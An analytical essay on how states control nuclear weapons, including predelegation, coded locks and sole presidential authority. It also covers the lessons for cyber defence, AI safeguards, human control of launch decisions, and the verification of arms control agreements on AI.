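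The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian commission. The early bombs had no locks, so custody was the only way to control who could set one off. When the military asked for custody in 1948, Truman refused because he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. That September, the National Security Council made it formal policy that the President would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

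Civilian custody kept the risk of a "never" error low, and at first the delay it added mattered little because the Air Force's bomber command expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 the command needed two hours. The Soviet Union now had bombers and hydrogen bombs, while the United States had almost no early warning and no quick way to send the President's order to its forces.

Eisenhower responded with predelegation, which authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. In 1956 he let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they had no time or means to reach the President. According to *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017), up to seven senior commanders held such authority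 between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

Feaver and Geers think predelegating launch authority to military commanders was better than the alternatives. The constitutional line of succession could have put a cabinet member who had never seen the war plans in charge of a nuclear war. Predelegation kept legal authority with the President, who could take control back once communications returned, and it cost almost nothing. But a commander with this authority must hold everything needed to send a valid order. Nobody lower in the chain of command can tell whether the President's conditions have been met, so preventing unauthorized use depends on the commander's integrity.

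In January 1961 Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate who faced Russian military action and couldn't reach him could start a thermonuclear war. Other standing orders, in force from 1957 to 1968, required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack, even one in which China had no part. Johnson changed these orders in 1968, as all his advisers recommended. Knight-Boyle concludes that the last formal predelegation of authority to use nuclear weapons ended in 1992, though Feaver and Geers say the public doesn't know whether any remains.

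Better warning and communications made it easier to return control to the President, and so did permissive action links, the coded locks on warheads. Some modern ones, Arceneaux notes, disable the weapon after repeated wrong codes. With such a lock, soldiers can hold a weapon without being able to use it, which civilian custody could never achieve. The lock isn't absolute. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, notes that experts have always expected it to delay unauthorised use and not to prevent it for ever. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.)

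Truman took sole authority over the bomb to stop people using it, but the usual argument for sole authority now is that one person can order its use quickly. Knight-Boyle reports that a command centre could send out the President's order in about a minute. Land-based missiles could launch two minutes after receiving it, and submarine missiles after about 15. The President picks from a short list of prepared attacks. Planners simplified the list after Jimmy Carter complained that the original was too complicated for a fast decision. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out that this arrangement leaves the President heavily dependent on the military for information and for the criteria for the decision.

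Locks on nuclear weapons cannot protect against a bad order from the President. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any nuclear order with him or Henry Kissinger. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, asked officers to call him about any such order. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the legal power to stop one.

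The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed that, except under enemy attack, the Defense Secretary should certify that a nuclear launch order is valid and the Attorney General that it is legal. Knight-Boyle objects that this gives unelected officials a veto. She also warns that a second person whose agreement was required might be dead or unreachable in a crisis. She concludes that the president's sole authority may be the best system available while nuclear weapons exist.

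Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, compared all nine current nuclear states and found no evidence that adversaries take a nuclear threat less seriously when carrying it out requires a collective decision. Lewis and Tertrais suggest requiring the US President to consult three senior officials when time permits, without giving any of them a veto.

### When states hand over the ability to launch

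Feaver distinguished assertive control, which keeps the ability to launch nuclear weapons with political leaders, from delegative control, which passes it down to commanders. Narang had used this distinction but came to think it misleading, because every state must eventually let someone in the military fire the weapons. He thought it more useful to ask when a state does this.

Arceneaux based his typology on when leaders give commanders the ability to launch nuclear weapons. Under delegative control, commanders can launch even in peacetime. Under conditional control, leaders keep the weapons locked or in pieces during peacetime but hand them over early in a crisis. Under assertive control, leaders wait until late in a crisis. To classify a country, he looked at who may give orders, whether the warheads are already on the missiles, and what locks the weapons have. The table combines his judgements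 with Narang's.

| Country | When commanders gain the ability to launch | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | In peacetime | Trusted, fairly autonomous armed forces |
| France | In peacetime, though some experts think control is tighter | Soviet army during the Cold War, military autonomy since |
| Pakistan | Early in a crisis | Stronger Indian army, unstable politics at home |
| North Korea | Probably early in a crisis | US forces nearby, unreliable communications |
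| Israel | Uncertain, probably not in peacetime | Civilians have kept the military out of nuclear decisions |
| South Africa (before it disarmed) | Late, if at all | Apartheid leaders' fear for their own survival |
| India | Late, possibly earlier now | Civilian dominance over the military |
| China | Late, even after a nuclear attack on China | Party control, no existential conventional threat |

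Pakistan is the clearest example of conditional control. In peacetime it seems to keep the parts of its weapons separate and under central control. Narang expects that if the Indian army mobilised, units with short-range nuclear missiles would assemble them and move towards the front, perhaps with few working locks. A brigadier who couldn't reach his superiors would then have to judge for himself whether the state was about to fall, so the threshold for nuclear use might differ from one brigadier to another.

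Arceneaux explains these differences by three factors, considered in order: whether the state faces a neighbour with much stronger conventional forces, whether its leaders fear losing power at home, and how much freedom its armed forces normally have. A strong neighbour pushes leaders to delegate, but fear of a coup or revolt makes them wait until a crisis starts. If neither threat is serious, armed forces that normally have more freedom also get more control over nuclear weapons.

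None of these questions concern how a warhead works, yet the answers correctly predict seven of the eight cases Arceneaux could assess. The exception is Israel, where he expected delegation. Random guessing among three types would do that well only about once in 400 attempts. However, Arceneaux both chose the questions and classified the outcomes, and he studied only India, Pakistan and South Africa in depth, using interviews with officials.

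Secrecy is the larger problem. The US government released its first documents on Eisenhower's predelegation only in 1998, about four decades after the events, and current descriptions of Pakistan or China could be wrong in similar ways. There are also too few nuclear-armed states to measure how much each cause contributes, since a strong neighbour, a nervous government and a poor communications network often occur together. But a single well-documented case can disprove a claim that nuclear weapons always lead to a particular command arrangement.

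### Does the bomb dictate one political order?

Winner argued that the bomb requires a centralised, rigidly hierarchical chain of command. A weak version of this claim is right, since every nuclear state has a chain of command and none lets missile crews decide for themselves whether to launch in normal times. But armies had hierarchies long before 1945 and also use them to control tanks, so the hierarchy may have little to do with the bomb.

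Nuclear-armed states have had different political arrangements, which contradicts the stronger claim that the bomb dictates a single one. Lewis and Tertrais found that Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel, where a prime minister traditionally commands the armed forces, tend to expect a collective decision on nuclear use. France and Russia are closer to the US model, in which one elected president decides. Apartheid South Africa and states under Communist Party rule have also had nuclear weapons. States have not always centralised the ability to launch, either. Eisenhower gave several commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and British submarine crews can fire without a code from London.

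Nuclear weapons seem to require that someone restrict access to them, but who does so, and until what point in a crisis, has varied greatly.

### Where the equipment matters

Submarines are the best test of whether technical facts matter, because a state's politics are the same on land and at sea. Narang suggests that India may keep its land-based missiles under political control until the end of a war but give submarine crews the ability to launch as soon as they leave port. A submarine usually carries missiles with the warheads already fitted, and it may lose contact with its government. Britain prepares for that loss of contact with a handwritten letter of instructions from the prime minister, locked in a safe on board, for the commander to follow if the government no longer exists. A theory based only on civil–military relations would not predict two systems of control under the same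 leaders.

Basing nuclear missiles on submarines doesn't determine whether crews can launch them without outside approval. US crews technically could until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded devices to its Trident missiles. Britain also uses Trident, but its crews can still launch without a code. China's missile submarines are noisy and easy to find, so it may send them out only late in a conflict.

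China's example suggests that a short missile flight time does not have to force a quick decision. Its forces practise assembling and firing weapons after a nuclear attack, and its leaders seem willing to retaliate more slowly. Waiting requires a command system that would still work after the attack. According to a rumour that Narang repeats, North Korea once relied on its mobile phone network for nuclear command, which an enemy would probably jam at once. A leader in that position has good reason to delegate launch authority early, whatever his relations with his generals.

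Arceneaux found that vulnerability to a first strike only weakly predicts whether a state will delegate control of its nuclear weapons. Vulnerability creates pressure to delegate, but leaders can resist it. India's command system was vulnerable for years, and its civilian leaders accepted the danger rather than give the armed forces more control.

The size of an arsenal determines which methods of control are practical. South Africa kept its six bombs in pieces, and assembling one required political, military and scientific representatives. Officials can supervise six bombs by hand, but not hundreds of missiles that have to be ready in two minutes.

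The decisive fact is sometimes a technical detail that no general theory would include. The former Defense Secretary William Perry and the policy analyst Tom Collina recommend taking US land-based missiles off high alert, which looks like a simple way to give a President more time. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official, told Knight-Boyle that the missiles' guidance systems were built to run continuously and fairly often fail to restart after crews switch them off for maintenance. Nobody knows how many would restart in a crisis. Weaver also thinks that two countries with missiles off alert would race to be ready first. That argument doesn't depend on engineering details, but the restart problem depends entirely on one missile's design, and new guidance systems could remove it.

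### Near-accidents and two theories of organisations

The political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether any organisation can keep the risk of accidental or unauthorised nuclear use low for decades. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used accidents and near-accidents in US nuclear forces to test two general theories about organisations.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. He argued that two attributes make a technology prone to disaster. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways operators can't foresee. The other is tight coupling, meaning that one failure leads to the next with little time or slack to intervene. Perrow thought that serious accidents in a system with a lot of both might be rare but were bound to happen eventually.

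High-reliability theorists are more optimistic. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and concluded that people can run dangerous technologies with extremely few accidents. Leaders have to put safety first, duplicate important equipment and staff, train people to act well on their own judgement, and learn from mistakes.

No nuclear weapon had ever been set off by accident, which seemed to support the optimists, so Sagan examined the near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made that alarm sound as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were heading for the runway when an officer drove out to stop them.

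In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the US base at Thule in Greenland. It had been circling to monitor the base's early-warning radar, so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from a Soviet attack. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Had the plane hit the base, the crash would have knocked out the radar that the plane was there to back up. Commanders would have lost contact with both at once, which is what they expected to see in a Soviet attack.

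Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. Duplicate safeguards had created new ways to fail, and organisations had often explained mistakes away instead of learning from them. The optimists can reply that somebody stopped each of these accidents in time, and near-accidents alone can't settle the dispute.

There has been no unauthorised nuclear explosion in eighty years, but the chance of such a record would still be one in twenty if the true risk were almost 4 per cent a year. The record therefore rules out a very dangerous system, but it is too short to show whether the annual risk is 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent. The rate of "always" errors is even harder to estimate, because no leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945.

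Later mistakes have been similar. Arceneaux describes how, in 2007, the US Air Force accidentally loaded six nuclear weapons onto a bomber, flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana, and left them unprotected on a runway for about ten hours before anyone noticed.

Perrow's theory can be stated without mentioning nuclear weapons, which counts in favour of general terms, and it correctly suggests looking for safeguards that interfere with each other. But the Air Force could not have learned from it to check the wiring in Wisconsin. Tight coupling is also partly a choice. People have hours to discover a mistake if a warhead is stored apart from its missile, but only minutes if the same warhead is on a missile at high alert.

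### Predelegation in cyber defence

Feaver and Geers tried applying the nuclear experience to cyber defence. Leaders considered giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons (predelegation) because attacks could be fast and come as a surprise, and because only trained specialists could handle the weapons. Cyber attacks have all three attributes. Even before anyone examines the technology, the general theory therefore clearly implies that cyber commanders should have authority to act without asking.

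Two facts about cyber attacks weaken this answer. The origin of a ballistic missile is evident, whereas most cyber investigations end at a hacked computer that the attacker has abandoned. Cyber attacks also do far less damage than a nuclear war, and defenders can sometimes undo that damage quickly. Eisenhower accepted the risks of predelegation because the alternative might have been no response at all. A government that can expect to keep functioning after a cyber attack has much less reason to accept those risks.

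Feaver and Geers conclude that if cyber commanders receive such authority, it will probably be for defence. Network administrators can already block harmful traffic, and they don't need to know who sent it. When malicious code got into US military networks in 2008, officials suspected a foreign intelligence service but couldn't be sure which. The Pentagon still responded by banning flash drives throughout its forces. Feaver and Geers think significant retaliation should wait until the attacker has been identified, but they would allow a strike on the attacking computer if nothing else could stop grave harm.

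Calling an attack "fast" also leaves out whether a person can take part in the response at all. Nuclear commanders would probably have had a few minutes to think, but some cyber attacks do their damage before any officer could read a report, so the authority to respond would have to go to software. The general theory treats both kinds of attack as fast, so it would have given bad advice here.

### Permissive action links for AI

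The Cold War superpowers sometimes worked together to make nuclear weapons safer. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines US dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia and China to explain why such help succeeded or failed. According to the summary of the study in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides both matter. When a safety technology is complex, experts from both countries have to work together closely rather than just explain it, and each side risks exposing its secrets.

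The idea of a permissive action link, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, is simple, but helping another country install one is difficult. A modern link is part of the warhead's design, so the helpers would have to learn how that country's warheads work. That country would also have to trust that the helpers hadn't added a way to disable the warheads.

Ding also considers what this means for proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". The idea is attractive because separating possession from use lets an owner hand out something dangerous without trusting everyone who holds it. This works for a warhead because the lock is built into an object that is very hard to make again. But anyone who copies a model's weights in usable form gets a model without the lock, so the developer would have to keep the weights on its own computers or put the lock into the chips.

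A second difference, which would remain even if nobody could copy the file, is that a warhead can deter while locked for its entire life, whereas a commercial model is worthless unless people use it constantly. A permissive action link checks whether someone has the right code, regardless of the reason for the launch. A lock on a model would be open nearly all the time and would have to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is much harder than checking a code.

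The United States and China seem unlikely to meet Ding's condition about trust. NTI (2026), a nuclear security organisation, says that competition between the two countries has derailed their official contacts on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met near Beijing in July 2026. If Ding is right, rivals could still share simple ideas about AI safety at meetings like this one, but probably not complex technology.

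### Keeping launch decisions with people

In November 2024 the United States and China publicly agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In an interview for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp called this a valuable first step but said progress since their original 2024 article had been modest. The Pentagon is using AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers, though they say nuclear operations are not its priority for AI. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, also treats the agreement as only a starting point.

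Other governments have made similar statements. In October 2026 India told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Governments have found it harder to agree on binding language. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems. According to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, no nuclear-armed state supported it, because they thought its vague wording could restrict military development. Pravda.Ru also cited a South China Morning Post report that the United States, China and Russia were discussing an agreement on human control around a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026.

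What "human control" of a weapon means in practice depends on what the person can see and how long they have to decide. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, broke protocol and refused to report a confirmed attack, because he thought a real one would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches, as Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts. Petrov could doubt the report because he understood what it implied. A president who has a few minutes and sees only software's conclusion from thousands of signals would satisfy the 2024 agreement, but would have much less basis for doubting that conclusion.

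The closest thing to an automatic launch system so far is Perimetr, which the Soviet Union built to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Lewis and Tertrais say that someone has to switch it on and that a person remains involved in the launch.

Governments may have a reason to give machines more control over nuclear weapons. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked more than 100 British MPs and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine Russia attacking Estonia and threatening NATO with nuclear weapons. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports that when a machine controlled the threat, members of the public were over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and MPs were about 9 per cent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Most people didn't change their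 minds, and people may respond differently in a real crisis. Still, a leader who wanted to frighten an opponent could gain from giving a machine control, or from pretending to, since the opponent would find it very hard to check.

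## A comparison of 24 weapon technologies and the agreements to limit them

Rivals find it hard to limit weapons they can't check on, and some weapons are much harder to check on than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to explain the difference with two attributes of a technology. They graded 24 weapon technologies on both and compared the grades with the history of arms control. This is the fullest test so far of whether a theory can use a technology's attributes in place of its name.

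### Telling attack from defence

Political scientists were already sorting weapons by their attributes in the 1970s. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked why states that only want to keep what they have still arm against each other. He described a security dilemma, in which a state that strengthens its forces to feel safer usually makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. He argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

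The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and offensive weapons look like defensive ones. Peaceful states then buy the same arms as aggressors and have good reason to strike first. Jervis thought Europe before the First World War came close to this, although its leaders were wrong to believe that attack had the advantage. When defence is easier and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming others, and aggressors reveal their intentions by the weapons they buy.

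Few weapons are purely offensive or purely defensive. A fort is close to purely defensive, since it can't be used to invade. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons, though these look just as defensive as a fort. Jervis conceded that no simple definition works, but he thought people could often judge whether a weapon was more useful for attack or for defence.

Like him, Vaynman and Volpe asked what an outsider can tell, but they asked whether a use is civilian or military rather than offensive or defensive. States negotiating over a weapon usually want to keep the civilian technology that resembles it, so they often argue about this distinction. This question also has to be answered first. In *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper from OpenAI about large AI models, Hickey (2024) points out that nobody can say whether another country's computing power is offensive or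 defensive before knowing whether it is military.

### What inspectors see

Arms races are expensive, so both sides should prefer an agreement that leaves them equally strong with fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) say they think states rarely reach one because inspectors see too much. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side learns how to win a war. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman point out that a state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

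In their model, state B might arm in secret and state A tries to detect it. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, B will keep to the deal when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that A detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal, G is what B would gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is what B can expect to lose by cheating, because the deal collapses if A catches B or B finishes the weapon and reveals it. The right side is what B can expect to gain.

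Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. B will then comply if A has at least a one in three chance of detecting cheating. If the weapon is worth 80 to B, the chance must be at least two in three.

If state A's satellites and spies can already catch more than half of all cheating by state B, the two states can agree to limit a weapon without inspections. Otherwise, B has to allow inspections. If inspections good enough to catch that much cheating would also show A how to defeat B, the states can't limit the weapon.

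The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because B could safely accept as many inspectors as A wanted.

Inspections in Iraq could reveal much more than its weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, almost always at places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the two countries went to war in 2003.

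Coe and Vaynman noted that the danger of inspections depends partly on the country. A state with a free press, for example, has fewer secrets to lose. Vaynman and Volpe set such differences aside to study the effect of the technology itself.

### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four things:

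- Physical characteristics: a battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, while some disease agents with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic.
- Development pathways: military and civilian versions may need different equipment and methods, or the same ones.
- Deployment patterns: armed forces may keep and use the technology in a visibly different way from civilians.
- Conversion speed: the longer it takes to turn the civilian version into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

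Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Vaynman and Volpe grade military and civilian use separately. For each, they look at the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, because cheap technologies tend to spread.

Inspections are riskier for the inspected country when a technology is widely used. An inspector checking a drone factory for compliance with a limit on armed drones might learn the weak points of other military drones, how many drones the country could build in wartime, and how the factory's commercial models work. A nuclear plant is separate from most other military and civilian activity, so an inspector there learns little about the rest of the armed forces.

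In the model, low distinguishability means spies and satellites catch less cheating, so states need inspectors. High integration means inspectors can do damage sooner. Combining the two attributes gives four zones with different predictions, which the table shows alongside what Vaynman and Volpe found.

| Zone | Technology | Prediction | Episodes with an agreement | Support for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
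| Permissive | Easy to distinguish, few uses | Few obstacles | 2 of 2 | 2 strong |
| Detection problem | Hard to distinguish, few uses | Intrusive inspections of a narrow range of activities | 3 of 6 | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
| Disclosure problem | Easy to distinguish, many uses | Monitoring from outside, or restricted inspections | 16 of 16 | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Dead zone | Hard to distinguish, many uses | Almost no agreements | 1 of 5 | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

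### What the 29 episodes show

The sample covers every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a vehicle for weapons, in the modern era. To avoid missing any, Vaynman and Volpe checked their list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed negotiations. Five of the technologies changed enough to count twice, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode, Vaynman and Volpe wrote a case study of whether states reached an agreement, how the states monitored it, and whether problems of detection or disclosure limited their options.

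They rated the support for their theory as strong in 23 episodes, moderate in one and neutral in five. No episode counted against it.

The theory is best at predicting how agreements are designed. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, because spies could easily recognise a half-built battleship. Where states needed inspectors to count widely used weapons, they restricted the inspections. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspections could happen. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, allowed very intrusive inspections but ended them after a set period.

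Military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, but the technology has few uses, which helps explain why states accepted international inspectors in their civilian plants. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use the inspections to steal nuclear trade secrets, but they mentioned no risk to the rest of their armed forces or industry.

Whether states reach any agreement seems to depend mostly on distinguishability. They reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where the technology was easy to distinguish, but in only 4 of the 11 where it was hard. Integration made no difference in the easy cases, although Vaynman and Volpe had expected only modest prospects for agreement when the technology had many uses. In the hard cases, states reached agreements on 3 of 6 technologies with few uses and 1 of 5 with many. Chance alone would produce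 a gap at least that large about one time in three.

### Rockets and space systems before and after 1970

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that moved from one zone to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of long-range missiles. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space sites by 1962, but the space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force, so analysts could see a rocket without knowing what it was for. The Americans asked to inspect both missile and space sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

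By the early 1970s missiles and space rockets no longer looked alike. Space rockets had grown larger, and they still burned liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites, while missiles had moved into hardened underground silos. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections and agreed with the Soviet Union to limit their missiles in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Rockets remained expensive and had few uses, so the only change was in how easily the two kinds could be told apart.

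Space systems changed in the opposite direction. In the 1960s, military and scientific satellites looked different from each other, followed different patterns and did only a few jobs. A 1966 American report concluded that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide bombs in orbit. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned such weapons without providing for verification.

Then both sides built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons, because they feared it could attack their satellites or drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans replied that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. Meanwhile, armed forces had come to rely on satellites for navigation, surveillance and targeting, and many industries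 used them too.

Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban without inspections, and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian space systems. The theory predicts almost exactly this combination of problems.

Bad relations between the superpowers can't fully explain these failures. The two countries signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making little progress. In 1987 they accepted detailed inspections of missiles but still could not agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons.

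Someone who knew only the words "rocket" and "satellite" could not have predicted either change. The two attributes are much better predictors. The theory is general, but an analyst needs technical facts to apply it, and grading the attributes correctly here required knowing about silos, boosters and docking.

Coe and Vaynman explained the change in missile talks differently, arguing that better satellites made the first SALT agreement possible because the United States no longer needed inspectors. Vaynman also wrote a study with Volpe, and they think the changes in the rockets mattered independently of the satellites. Both causes probably helped, but two negotiations are too few to show how much each contributed.

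### How reliable the grades are

Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies themselves, knowing which agreements states had reached. Their written criteria left room for judgement. For example, they gave the same grades to chemical technology and to biological technology since 1953, judging that both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and that the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they placed chemical technology in the detection zone, where the theory fits the Chemical Weapons Convention's intrusive inspections, and biological technology in the dead zone, where it fits the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of a verification system.

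This matters a good deal because the sample is so small. If both technologies belonged in the dead zone, that zone would have two agreements in six episodes and the detection zone would have two in five, so integration would hardly seem to matter. If both belonged in the detection zone, the dead zone would have no agreements, but the theory would then predict inspections for the biological treaty, which has none.

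Aircraft are another doubtful case. Vaynman and Volpe grade fixed-wing aircraft as easy to distinguish from 1903 to 2020. But Coe and Vaynman quote British and American officials who could not draw a line between civil and military aviation after the First World War, which was one reason the great powers failed to limit air forces. Regrading those aircraft would put them in the dead zone and so support the theory, but the need to regrade them also suggests that a single grade for more than a century is too coarse.

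Some of the predictions are hard to falsify. The failed missile freeze and the successful nuclear inspections both count as strong support, because detection was the main difficulty in each. The lack of any agreement counts as strong support in the case of motor vehicles, but as neutral in the cases of early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, where Vaynman and Volpe judged that other factors had made arms control unattractive. These ratings depend on knowing why states did not agree, which is harder to establish than whether they agreed.

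The theory also assumes that politics and other factors are equal. Vaynman and Volpe discuss rival explanations in their case studies and don't claim that technology alone determines the outcome. But they count export controls and terms imposed on defeated countries as agreements, and in those cases power may matter more than any difficulty with inspections. They rate the three technologies limited only by terms imposed on defeated countries (airships, railcars and torpedoes) as neutral. The 29 episodes are also not fully independent, because some share a treaty. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces, for example, covered both combat aircraft and armoured vehicles.

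A better test would use graders who understood the technologies but didn't know the history of the negotiations. They would probably reach the same result when comparing rockets and space systems, because intelligence reports from the time describe the changes. The claim that integration prevents agreement is less certain.

### AI and the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones from the outside, so verifying a limit would require access to their inner workings. Armed forces and companies will also use AI so widely that this access could expose many other secrets. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

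That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. States failed to agree in four of the five dead-zone episodes, but if each episode had a 50% chance of success, at least four would still fail about 19% of the time.

The sample also excludes components such as microprocessors, and technologies such as electricity that improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe had a good reason to exclude them. Most would have fallen in the dead zone, and no international agreement limits them, so including them would have made the theory look better. States also had little to gain from limiting them. But Vaynman and Volpe describe AI itself as an "enabling technology", so their forecast is about a kind of technology they mostly left out. Cyber weapons are probably the closest match to AI in the sample, and states have considered limiting them without reaching an agreement.

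For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities. In effect, they recommend technology-neutral rules where states can't verify technology-specific ones. A ban on disabling another country's satellites would apply whether or not the attacker used AI, and states could see that a satellite had stopped working without inspecting any code.

They acknowledge the drawback that states can respond only after the damage is done. This may be tolerable when the damage is a broken satellite, but not when it is a catastrophe. States also have to know who was responsible, which is often difficult after a cyber attack.

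Hickey is more hopeful about making AI easier to distinguish. He agrees that large AI models have many uses but rates how distinguishable they are at each stage of building and using them. Algorithms score very low, training data low, computing power low to medium, the software built around a model medium, and the hardware it controls high. The data used to fine-tune a model can also reveal its purpose. Satellite images of missiles, for example, suggest more about a developer's plans than general text from the internet does.

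One of Hickey's proposals is a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after an agreement that let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Governments would test each other's models for dangerous abilities. This would work best for models that are already public, because anyone can run the tests and so governments would reveal very little. Rivals are likely to worry most about military models, but these may have been trained on secret data, and Hickey expects governments to be cautious about sharing their test results. An inspector would also struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, since its owner could easily change the software.

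Limiting the weapons that use AI seems more promising. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea because it would not work well against Russian missiles, so he could believe that it was aimed at Iran. A more general AI model might make such a system more versatile, but attacking distant targets would probably still require different hardware. Inspectors can check a missile's range without seeing the code that guides it. This approach avoids the dead zone by regulating weapons instead of AI, so it does not limit models that plan military operations or break into computer networks.

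Later work applies these ideas to AI without testing them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses both theories of arms control and concludes that agreements on AI in general are unlikely to succeed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that AI's military and civilian uses are inseparable and its software is impossible to observe. But it rates the military and civilian uses of nuclear technology as separable, while Vaynman and Volpe grade them as hard to distinguish. Analysts disagree about a technology that inspectors have studied for decades, so their grades for AI are probably not very reliable either.

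*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats nuclear arms control as a satisfactory template but argues that arms control for AI is not yet safely achievable, and calls for technical research. A way to check one fact about a model without revealing anything else would remove the obstacle that the theory relies on. Negotiators did something similar for the INF Treaty, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

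The 2024 agreement between the United States and China on human control of nuclear launches fits the advice to limit behaviour, since it restricts one use of AI rather than the technology itself. But the agreement is a single public statement, which is weak evidence for a theory about verified agreements. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to grade several military uses of AI now and compare the grades with any agreements states reach later.

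## Studies of technology-neutral legislation, from copyright to the EU AI Act

Where inspectors can't check a weapon, Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting what states do, regardless of the technology they use. Lawmakers have written domestic laws this way for decades, mostly on telecommunications, copyright and surveillance, and legal scholars have studied how those laws have worked. The European Union took the same approach in its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, but made a large exception for general-purpose models.

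### Three meanings of neutrality

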